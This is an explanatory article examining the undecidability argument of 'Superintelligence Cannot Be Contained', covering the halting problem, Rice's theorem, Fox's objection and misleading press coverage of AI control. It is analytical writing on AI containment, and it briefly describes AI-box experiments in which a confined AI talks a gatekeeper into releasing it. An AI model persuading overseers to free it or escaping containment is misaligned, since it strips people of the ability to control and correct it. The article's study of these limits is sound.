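# "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained": the argument from undecidability

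## The containment question and the computability theory behind it

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. It concludes from this that nobody can totally contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

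The six authors are Manuel Alfonseca of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, Antonio Fernández Anta of the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid, Lorenzo Coviello of the University of California San Diego and Andrés Abeliuk of the University of Chile. They posted a preprint in July 2016 and published an expanded version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021 (volume 70, pages 65–76). In the abstract of the expanded version, they slightly narrowed their claim that containment is impossible in principle to cover only "total containment".

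"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" starts with the question of whether testing could ever make human experts certain that a superintelligence was safe to release. In the best case, engineers have a perfect box, and a superintelligence inside it can harm no one. The experts could then examine the system and decide whether, and under what circumstances, to let it out.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already given a pessimistic answer. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) proposed a more secure confinement protocol that might delay harm while people still benefited from the system, and advised never letting an AI out of the box. Yampolskiy went further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method and can hope at best for "Safer AI".

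In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted boxing and other methods into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its makers might box it in, make it depend on rewards from humans, run it on poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down when it becomes dangerous. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Its makers might program ethical principles into it, teach it to stay within certain limits, give it a procedure for finding better moral rules, or add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 13*, the book holds that developers cannot rely on simply watching how the system behaves, so neither class includes that method.

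Bostrom showed the weaknesses of these methods mostly through scenarios in which a sensible precaution backfires. Alfonseca and colleagues wanted to prove a theorem, and they used computability theory, the part of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do.

### Machines and decision problems

A program is a list of instructions. David Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that three kinds are enough: add one to a stored number, subtract one from it, and jump to another line of the program if a stored number is zero. A programmer can use these to build addition, then multiplication, and then everything else a computer does. Because a jump can go backwards, even a tiny program can run forever. If memory starts full of zeros, the single line "if location 0 holds zero, go to this line" never finishes.

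Alan Turing had described an even simpler model in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape, which gives it unlimited memory. The tape is divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At every step, the machine reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the current state together determine which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state it enters next.

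Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a description of any other Turing machine, together with an input for it, and produce the result that machine would have produced. Programs can therefore be treated as data, and one program can examine or run another. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, the unproven assumption that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can. This assumption is why a proof about Turing machines counts as a proof about algorithms in general.

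A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every member of some set of inputs, such as "Is this whole number prime?" A problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm does. The definition sets no time limit, so an algorithm that needs a trillion years still counts if it always finishes.

Most decision problems are undecidable, meaning that no program decides them. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a short counting argument for this. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs could in principle be put in a numbered list. Every set of strings defines a decision problem (is this string in the set?), and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no numbered list can hold all such sets. There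 are therefore more problems than programs. The counting argument does not supply an interesting example of an undecidable problem.

### The halting problem

The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop.

Suppose someone had written a program H that solves it. Given any program p and any input x, H reports "stops" or "runs forever", always correctly and always after a finite time. Now use H as a component of a new program, q, which takes the text of a program p as its input and works like this:

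1. Run H to find out whether p stops when its input is p's own text.
2. If H reports "stops", go into an endless loop.
3. If H reports "runs forever", stop at once.

The program q can then run on its own text. If q stops, it must have reached step 3, so H wrongly reported that this run goes on forever. If q does not stop, it must be looping in step 2, so H wrongly reported that this run stops. The construction does not depend on how H works inside, so every possible H fails on at least one case, including any H that nobody has thought of yet.

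Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, and Alfonseca and colleagues also credit the result to Turing. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), Hamkins and Nenu report that the paper contains neither the problem nor the proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he never uses the word "halt". The argument above goes back to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did prove that no algorithm can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu consider this so close to the halting problem that Turing "essentially proved" the later result. The containment argument doesn't depend on who gets the credit.

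The proof that the printing problem is undecidable is a good first example of a reduction, the technique used in nearly everything that follows. We can change any program so that it prints a special symbol, used nowhere else, just before it halts. The changed program prints the symbol exactly when the original halts, so an algorithm for the printing problem could solve the halting problem by determining whether the symbol ever appears. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, none solves the printing problem either.

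To show that a new problem is undecidable, one translates a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one, so that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. It is easy to get this direction backwards.

### What undecidability leaves open

A problem is undecidable if no single method works for all cases, which does not imply that any particular case is impossible to settle. For example, any program without backward jumps stops, and a checker can easily verify this. Yampolskiy, who is among the most pessimistic researchers on control, grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully verified from its source code.

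The theorem guarantees that any proposed method fails on some programs. According to Englert and colleagues, it may wrongly report that a program stops, wrongly report that a program runs forever, or never give an answer. There must be infinitely many such failures, since a programmer could fix a finite number with a table of corrections.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting can't prove that a program will never stop. A program that has run for a million steps might still stop at step 1,000,001, and the same holds for any other limit. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable, meaning that one procedure eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

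An observer can sometimes tell that a machine will never halt by watching for repetition. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same memory contents, it will repeat the same loop forever. But some programs run forever without repeating themselves. Evans gives the example of a machine that writes a 0, moves right and does the same again, so its tape is never the same twice. An observer can still work out that this simple machine never halts, but other programs are too complex for that.

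Suppose a program searches through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and all exponents n of 3 or more, and stops if it finds a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It never stops, because Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Running the program could not have established this, but Andrew Wiles's proof, which Englert and colleagues date to 1994, did. People can sometimes prove that a particular program will never do a particular thing by reasoning about it, but no algorithm can do that reasoning for every program. This makes it hard to certify programs as harmless, because a harmful act is visible when it happens, but the absence of harm so far is little evidence that a program will never cause any.

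### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) showed that, beyond halting, a whole family of questions about programs is undecidable. The exact wording of this result matters here, and *Rice's Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2024), a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, states it carefully.

A Turing machine accepts an input if it stops on that input with the answer "yes". A property of the sets of inputs that Turing machines accept is non-trivial if some of these sets have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether the set of inputs it accepts has any given non-trivial property.

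"Accepts no input" is a property of this kind. It depends only on which inputs a machine accepts, so two machines that accept the same inputs either both have it or both lack it, and by Rice's theorem it is undecidable. The theorem does not cover "has ten states", because a machine with ten states and another with eleven may accept exactly the same inputs. Counting the states is enough to decide that property. A property is called *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes, and *syntactic* if it also depends on how the program is written or runs.

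The proof is by reduction. Assume that the empty set lacks the property (otherwise, use the property's negation), and pick a machine G whose accepted set has it. Now take any machine M and input x, and build a new machine that first runs M on x, whatever its own input, and then runs G on its own input only if M accepts. The new machine accepts exactly what G accepts if M accepts x, and accepts nothing otherwise, so it has the property exactly when M accepts x. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore also decide whether M accepts x, which is undecidable for much the same reason as halting.

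Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a machine runs, some of which are decidable and some of which are not. Hadzilacos notes that one can decide whether a machine started on an empty tape ever moves left, but not whether it ever stops. Proving that the second question is undecidable takes a separate argument. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem more loosely, as covering "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. The ten-state example shows that this version is false. A program harms humans through what it does in the world while it runs, so it is not obvious that the correct version applies to harm.

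### Earlier proofs about harmful programs

Researchers had applied undecidability to dangerous software long before 2016. Fred Cohen, who did the first formal work on computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, then supposed that a perfect detector D existed, and described a program that runs D on itself and infects other files only if D reports that it is not a virus. If D calls the program a virus, the program infects nothing and so is not one, but if D clears it, it infects other files and is a virus. D is wrong either way, so no program can detect every virus without error.

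The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), gives the same proof, with limits that apply well beyond viruses. Any *particular* virus can be detected. If a virus marks infected files with the line 1234567, a scanner can look for that line, though the attacker can then change the mark to 123456. Cohen also concluded that the only provably safe policy at the time was isolation, with no sharing of programs between users, and called that unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from others' work. Yampolskiy's advice about the box has the same drawback.

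Evans proves Cohen's result by reduction. Given any program P, Evans constructs a new program that runs P and then infects a file. The infection happens only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. This argument fails if P itself infects files and then runs forever, because the detector would correctly report a virus even though P never stops. Evans prevents this by redirecting everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system, so that P itself can do no lasting damage. Alfonseca and colleagues use nearly the same construction for harm to humans and face the same problem.

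Englert and colleagues applied the argument to machine ethics using a variant of the trolley problem. An engineer with a bad record delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must detain the engineer if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release the engineer otherwise. One choice is clearly right, the robot has all the information, and chance plays no part. Still, no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software.

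They then showed that the result holds even if the engineer also promises that the software always finishes quickly, which would seem to avoid the halting problem. For any program B with an input y, the engineer can write switch software that, on receiving n signals, simulates the first n steps of B on y. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train towards the workers; if not, it keeps the switch safe. This software always finishes, in time proportional to n. But some sequence of signals makes it dangerous exactly when B stops on y, so a robot that could always judge whether such software is safe for all possible inputs could solve the halting problem.

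Englert and colleagues opposed building lethal autonomous weapons at all. For intelligent machines in general, they recommended formal verification, which would require the producer to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Their theorem does not rule this out, because checking a finished proof is decidable even where finding one for every program is not.

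## The proofs that harm and superintelligence are undecidable

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. The first, Harm(R, D), takes a program R and an input D, which stands for the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. The second, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it otherwise. Given Harm, Control takes only a few lines to write, so all the difficulty lies in Harm. The harming problem is to give the right answer for every R and D, and their Theorem 1 is that this problem is undecidable.

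### The reduction

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, much like Evans's proof about viruses. It uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine, and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Call HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans.

If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the second step and harms humans. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never leaves the first step and harms no one. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

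Now suppose that someone had written a version of Harm that always answers correctly in finite time. To find out whether T halts on I, they could give Harm the program HaltHarm, with the pair (T, I) as its input:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ HaltHarm harms humans when run on (T, I) ⇔ T halts on I

This method wouldn't require running HaltHarm, so it would harm no one and always return an answer. It would work for every T and every I, and so would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so nobody can write Harm.

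Alfonseca and colleagues also write that a solution to the harming problem "must simulate the execution of R(D)" in isolation, and in their abstract they attribute the impossibility to the need for such simulations. This claim is doubtful, since a checker might read a program's code without running it, or search for a proof that the program is safe. The proof doesn't depend on the claim, because the reduction uses only Harm's answers and so rules out a perfect checker of any design.

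### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the machine T do no harm while it runs. If T could hurt someone without ever stopping, Harm might correctly return TRUE for a machine that never halts, and its answer would no longer determine whether T halts. Evans had to work around the same difficulty with viruses. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world, since it only reads and writes symbols on its tape.

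HarmHumans() must also exist. The computer that runs HaltHarm must be able to do something that would certainly hurt people, such as shutting off a hospital's ventilators. If a computer controls nothing and nobody ever reads its output, no program on it harms anyone, and a one-line checker that always returns FALSE is always right. The theorem therefore applies only to machines that can do some damage. Alfonseca and colleagues add that HarmHumans() takes a finite time, though the proof would work just as well if the routine did its damage and then kept running.

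Finally, "harm" needs an exact definition, which is hard to give, because a decision problem must have a correct answer in every instance. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it is harm to insult people, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely an injury must be before it counts. The proof doesn't depend on these borderline cases, because HaltHarm either calculates in isolation or does something blatantly harmful. The harming problem is undecidable under any exact definition that counts the calculation as harmless and the blatant act as harmful.

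### A safety checker would settle Goldbach's conjecture

In a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler, Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 = 2 + 2 and 10 = 3 + 7. Let T be a machine that goes through the even numbers in order, starting from 4. For each one, T tries all pairs of smaller primes, which takes a finite time. T moves on if some pair adds up to the number and halts if none does. T therefore halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

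With this T inside it, HaltHarm searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and attacks people if it finds one. If Harm returns FALSE for this program, T never stops, so every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Harm returns TRUE, T eventually finds a counterexample. Either way, determining whether the program is safe to run would settle the conjecture.

As of December 2026, Goldbach's conjecture is still open. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version in September. In that version, each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This allows every prime, but also numbers such as 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint posted on 4 December, still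 treats the original as a conjecture.

Until recently, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, would have worked equally well as an example, because a program can search for counterexamples to that too. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). A checker could now declare that program safe by looking up the result. Theorem 1 still holds because any given checker fails on infinitely many other programs.

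The Goldbach program gives a sense of how much a perfect safety checker would have to know, but it does not prove that anything is undecidable. Of two useless checkers, one that always returns TRUE and one that always returns FALSE, one is right about this program, even though nobody knows which.

### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because it is undecidable whether a machine is intelligent. They derive this claim from Rice's theorem and give no reduction for it. They wrongly take the theorem to cover any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples.

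The correct theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend only on what a machine computes. Several of the paper's other examples are semantic, such as whether a machine accepts exactly one string, as a password checker should. But Alfonseca and colleagues never show that superintelligence is a semantic property.

The mistake barely affects the paper's claim about harm, because the proof of Theorem 1 does not use Rice's theorem. The correct version of Rice's theorem may also apply to harm. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as one that acts on the world as a function of its program's output. If a program can do harm only through its output, then two programs that always give the same output do the same harm, so harm is a semantic property. The claim about superintelligence, however, has no proof other than the one that uses Rice's theorem.

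### Fox's objection

Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado Boulder, objected to this use of Rice's theorem. Fox agrees that computability theory limits every intelligent machine, since no known physical process, even one involving black holes, can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. But Fox disagrees about which questions Rice's theorem can be used to answer.

Fox first distinguishes machines from the functions they compute. A machine's function pairs each input with the output the machine leaves on its tape when it stops, and has no value for inputs on which the machine never stops. Infinitely many machines compute any given function, because a programmer can add pointless loops to a program without changing its output. Fox calls a set of functions a *property* and a set of machines a *trait*.

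A trait is semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Otherwise it is syntactic. Fox proves that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, which is Rice's theorem restated for machines. The theorem does not by itself show whether a syntactic trait is decidable.

Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic, because speed matters. If ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each message, its replies might have been impressive, but Fox thinks the wait would have affected people's judgment of its intelligence. Fox therefore conjectures that intelligence is *time-bounded*, meaning that there is a computable function t such that every intelligent machine stops within t(n) steps on every input of length n.

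This conjecture implies that intelligence is syntactic. Adding enough pointless loops to any intelligent machine makes it exceed the limit. The new machine computes the same function but is too slow to count as intelligent. Rice's theorem then does not apply, so the argument that superintelligence is undecidable fails.

Fox makes the same conjecture about moral machines, using the example of a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. The bus has one second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and crashing head-on into a car full of elderly people. If its program takes longer, the bus goes over the cliff, whichever option the program would have chosen.

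Someone could instead define intelligence without a time limit, judging a machine purely by its answers, however long they took. Intelligence would then be a semantic property, and it would be undecidable, as Alfonseca and colleagues claim, as long as some machines were intelligent and others were not. They don't say whether their definition includes speed, and the one they quote from Bostrom, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", doesn't settle it.

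Fox applies similar reasoning to containment, where the objection is much weaker. Fox supposes that some strings are classified, meaning that their release could harm people. A contained machine must never output a classified string or leak one while it is working. A machine could write a classified string on its tape, erase it, and then do exactly what some contained machine does. The two machines compute the same function, but anyone watching the first machine's tape could have read the classified string. Containment in this sense is therefore syntactic, and Fox concludes that nobody has yet shown whether it is decidable.

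A direct reduction, though, does not depend on whether a trait is semantic or syntactic, and one like Theorem 1 works here. Consider a machine that simulates T on I and prints a classified string if the simulation ends. If T halts, the machine is not contained. If T runs forever, the machine prints nothing, and it is contained provided that the simulation itself leaks nothing. Alfonseca and colleagues make the corresponding assumption when they treat T as harmless. The assumption is somewhat less safe under Fox's definition, which counts even a secret spelled out in the left and right movements of the machine's head as a leak. The reduction would need repair if the definition were read so strictly that simulating an arbitrary program could itself be a leak, but on more ordinary readings containment is undecidable.

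Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, but for a poor reason. In five experiments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text chat alone, to let it out. He succeeded three times. This is evidence that people can be persuaded, but it has no bearing on whether any algorithm can tell contained machines from others.

### Would a time limit help?

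The objection removes the paper's argument that superintelligence is undecidable, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is decidable, and Fox doesn't claim that it does. Fox offers one test that could still prove undecidability. A trait is undecidable if it includes every machine that computes some function, plus a finite number (at least one) of machines that don't compute it. The test can never succeed for a time-bounded trait, because such a trait always leaves out the machines that compute the function with too many pointless loops.

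A time limit might make intelligence easier to recognise, because a machine that always meets the limit cannot run forever. But someone would first have to check that the machine meets it on every input. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) determined when an algorithm can check this.

For Turing machines with several tapes, no algorithm can check whether a machine always obeys a time limit that allows at least n + 1 steps for every input length n. The proof is another reduction. Given any machine M, build a new machine that, on an input of length n, simulates n + 1 steps of M on a blank tape, using the input to count the steps. The new machine then stops on time if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. It therefore obeys the limit on every input if and only if M never halts, so an algorithm that could check the limit would solve the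 halting problem. A limit that drops below n + 1 steps at even one length is easy to check, because any machine that obeys it reads only a fixed number of symbols and a finite number of tests is enough.

Single-tape machines are less efficient at counting steps while simulating another machine, so an algorithm can check more time limits for them. Gajser proved that an algorithm can check well-behaved limits that grow more slowly than n log n, such as 100n + 1, but not limits of n + 1 steps or more that grow at least as fast as n log n. Machines that obey the slower-growing limits can recognise only regular languages, which are the patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They cannot tell whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula balance, so they are too weak to be superintelligent.

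The checker must also be given the exact limit. No algorithm can decide whether a machine runs in polynomial time, meaning within some power of the input length, unless the polynomial is specified. Gajser (2013) explains in *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* that the same is true of linear time unless the constants C and D are given. Fox conjectures that there is a limit on intelligent machines but does not specify it.

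These results do not prove that intelligence is undecidable, because they are about the set of *all* machines that meet a deadline, and under Fox's conjecture the intelligent machines are only some of these. Part of an undecidable set can be easy to recognise. For example, a programmer can give a program a step counter that shuts it down after t(n) steps, and a checker can confirm by reading the code that the counter is there.

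A direct reduction gets further, using the trick from Englert and colleagues' railway switch. Let G be a superintelligent machine with several tapes, and M any other machine. We can build a new machine that, given a question of length n, first simulates n steps of M on a blank tape. If M has not halted by then, the new machine answers as G would; otherwise it prints a zero. The new machine takes only about n steps longer than G. It gives G's answer to every question if M never halts, but answers every question beyond a certain length with a zero if M halts.

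An algorithm that could always tell whether the new machine was superintelligent could therefore be used to decide whether M halts. So superintelligence is undecidable, even with a time limit, if its definition requires good answers to questions of every length and some machine G meets that definition with a little time to spare. The argument fails if only questions up to some fixed length count. A checker could then, in principle, ask a machine every such question, stop it at the deadline and grade the answers, provided the definition was exact enough to grade them by.

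## From the theorem to the headline

Theorem 1 is about an algorithm that sorts program runs into harmful and harmless ones. The paper's title is about containing a superintelligence, and most of the headlines that followed were about controlling one. Each claim is broader than the one before.

### What the paper means by containment

Control(R, D) acts only once, before the program starts, and blocks the run exactly when Harm returns TRUE. It doesn't monitor the program as it runs, cut off its access to anything, or change its goals.

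Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever "there is a reason to predict" that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Locking the machine in a sealed room forever doesn't count as containing it, because that would also prevent harmless actions. Containment in this sense depends on prediction, unlike containment in the ordinary sense. A zookeeper can contain a tiger with a cage without predicting when it would attack someone.

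The paper opens with a superintelligence in a perfect box, where it is already contained in the ordinary sense. The open question is whether experts could ever verify that it is safe to let out. The theorem bears on that question, but the title is about whether a superintelligence can be contained.

Bostrom's "control problem" is wider still: the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence acts in accordance with human interests. Alfonseca and colleagues describe it this way, but later use the same name for computing Control(R, D). Solving one would not solve the other. A machine that did nothing would pass Control without serving anyone's interests, and engineers might give one machine good goals without having any method for judging all other programs.

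### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Corollary 3 is that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning no algorithm can do what Control is supposed to do. For programs in general, this follows immediately from Theorem 1, because anyone with a working Control could find out whether a run was harmful by checking whether Control blocked it.

To connect this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which has three parts. The superintelligence's program R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. Its possible inputs D must include every input that a universal machine can take. The language R is written in must contain at least one harmful operation, HarmHumans().

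Harm can be undecidable even for one fixed program. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a single program, HaltHarm, and varies only its input. Engineers could fully understand both steps of HaltHarm and still have no algorithm that determines, for every input pair (T, I), whether it will hurt anyone. Checking only the one superintelligence they had built, rather than every program, therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

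HaltHarm runs any machine it receives and then does harm if that machine halts, but Assumption 2 requires only that a superintelligence be *able* to run any machine. Another program could run T on I, just as HaltHarm does, but then print "finished" instead of calling HarmHumans(). This program can simulate a universal machine, it takes the same inputs as HaltHarm, and a programmer can write it in a language that contains HarmHumans(). It therefore satisfies Assumption 2. Yet it never harms anyone, so a checker that always returns FALSE is right about it for every input.

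Alfonseca and colleagues support their assumption with Turing's 1948 remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows rules is in effect a universal machine. A nurse with enough paper could work through any Turing machine, and could also switch off a ventilator. If the nurse obeyed every order of the form "work through this machine, and switch off the ventilator if it halts", no algorithm could decide in all cases whether the nurse would do harm. But a nurse who refused such orders would be just as good at working through Turing machines, so being a universal machine is not enough for the argument.

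The undecidability result applies to a particular superintelligence only if, for any program T and input I, the system can be put in a situation where it does harm exactly when T halts on I. An AI that obeyed every order would meet this condition, but a more cautious one might not. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

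Alfonseca and colleagues give a reason to think that useful systems could not be restricted in this way. They argue that people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a Turing-complete programming language, in which programmers can write any program. This is a good reason to expect such a system to be very complicated. But programmers write plenty of simple, predictable programs in Turing-complete languages, so the choice of language gives little reason to think that a useful system could not be restricted.

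Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with recognising *busy beavers* to show how hard it would be in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols before halting as any halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can recognise all busy beavers, and even tiny machines can be hard to analyse. In 2010, Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with far more states, would be even harder to judge. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, since a million-line program with no backward jumps is far easier to judge than Kropitz's machine.

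### The authors' own limits

The body of the 2021 paper is more cautious than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues explain in the glossary that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable. In a new paragraph after Corollary 3, they compare containment with other incomputable problems on which researchers have made progress by accepting approximate answers. In the best case, they write, people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

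An arbitrarily small error rate may be less comforting here than in most engineering, where it would be an excellent result. If the rate is the share of all programs that a checker misjudges, a low rate is little evidence that the checker is right about any particular program. A superintelligence would not be a program picked at random, and it might well be one that the checker misjudges.

They also admit that people already rely on software that nobody has proved safe. No one can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people use their phones every day and it hasn't happened. Alfonseca and colleagues say it is "not obvious" that a superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense, and they say computability theory cannot answer the question. They conclude only that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that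 another poses *no* catastrophic risk.

When Alfonseca and colleagues revised their abstract, they narrowed their claim to "total containment" but strengthened another phrase. In 2016 they called the simulations that strict containment supposedly requires "theoretically (and practically) infeasible", and in 2021 they replaced "infeasible" with "impossible". The theorem doesn't support the word "practically" in either version, because a problem can be undecidable in general and still easy in every case that comes up in practice.

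### How the news reported it

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, covered the preprint within days in *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible* (2016). Its reporter, Jordan Pearson, explained the proof as a paradox in which one would have to simulate the AI to contain it, but the AI already simulates everything else. The proof involves no such paradox. Pearson also warned readers that this was "all theory", and suggested that people might make an algorithm behave well even if they could not predict the behaviour of every other algorithm.

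Alfonseca told Pearson by email that the proof used a standard method of reducing one problem to another and then applying what is known about the second to the first. An undecidability proof works in the opposite direction, and the paper correctly reduces the halting problem to the harming problem. Alfonseca also made a stronger claim than the theorem, writing, "I believe that if [superintelligent] AI were possible, it would not be feasible" to ensure that it never harmed humans.

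The expanded version got much more attention, largely because of the Max Planck Society's press release of 11 January 2021, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. According to the release, the researchers had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Near the end, it includes the far more accurate claim that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

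Even if every checker fails on some programs, it doesn't follow that there is a machine nobody could control by any means. The release even describes one means of control, which is to cut the AI off from the internet and all other devices. The only drawback it mentions is that this would make the AI much less useful. That may be an excellent reason not to do it, but it has nothing to do with computability.

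The release also contains the explanation that journalists quoted most. Rahwan said that an algorithm commanding an AI not to destroy the world "could inadvertently halt its own operations". If that happened, he said, people would not know whether the algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI.

This obscures the real difficulty, which is that a checker may never halt. If it halts with the right answer, its operators have what they wanted, and they can see that it has halted. But suppose a checker works by simulating programs, and its operators give it HaltHarm with the Goldbach machine inside. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the simulation runs forever and the checker never answers. After a year, the operators still couldn't tell whether an answer would ever come. Rahwan's remark about not knowing whether the algorithm is still analysing comes close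 to this, but the uncertainty comes from a checker that keeps running, not one that stops. Even then, the AI hurts nobody if the operators keep it switched off while they wait.

A day later, TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) repeated Rahwan's explanation. It also said that a containment algorithm would have solved Bostrom's control problem, treating the two meanings of "control problem" as one. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from Fernández Anta's institute, used much the same text as the Max Planck release under a milder headline.

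In IEEE Spectrum, Charles Q. Choi wrote more carefully that control "may be theoretically impossible". But in the opening paragraphs reprinted in Electronic Specifier's *Good news about superintelligent AI*, he added that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting a superintelligent AI when someone is on the verge of creating it. That claim rests on the paper's faulty use of Rice's theorem.

The longest-lived version came from the news site ScienceAlert, which first published David Nield's article in January 2021 and reissued it several times. One reissue led Mind Matters' *Two Computer Doomsday Scenarios* (2022) to write of a computer "that couldn’t just be turned off", although the theorem is not about off switches. Mind Matters doubted that anyone could build such a machine. ScienceAlert updated the article again in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and a reader shared that version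 on the forum Hacker News in 2026.

In the 2023 version of *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, Nield answers the question of whether people could control a superintelligence with "Almost definitely not". Nield's main reason is that control would require simulating the superintelligence, and people cannot simulate something they cannot comprehend.

The proof doesn't give this reason, and the reason is false. A universal Turing machine can simulate any program, whether or not anyone understands what the program is for. The two-step program in the proof is also easy to understand. Nield seems to have combined two statements that the paper makes but doesn't use to prove Theorem 1: that a superintelligence's objectives might be incomprehensible to humans, and that containment requires simulation.

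Nield also explains, correctly, that people can tell whether *some* programs halt but have no method that works for all of them. A few sentences later, though, Nield concludes that nobody could be sure about *any* program written to stop AI from harming humans. The same leap appears in the Max Planck headline.

The most careful public statement came from Alfonseca, who wrote in an email to the technology site Synced that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all" (*Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, January 2021). Even this goes a little too far, because it suggests that there are particular cases in which control is impossible. The theorem shows only that for every checker there is a program it gets wrong. There can't be a program that every checker gets wrong, because for any given run, either a checker that always answers TRUE or one that always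 answers FALSE is right.

Alfonseca also told Synced that if nobody ever builds an AI as capable as a human, the theorem "will become just a theoretical exercise". But Theorem 1 includes no condition about intelligence, and HaltHarm doesn't need any. The theorem also applies to an ordinary hospital computer that can switch off ventilators.

### Haider's use of the result

Some academic work has also treated the theorem as proof that control is impossible. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (2024), Haider argues that the containment problem is "fundamentally unsolvable", and that neither capability control nor motivation selection can completely contain a superintelligence. Haider defines complete control as the ability to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario.

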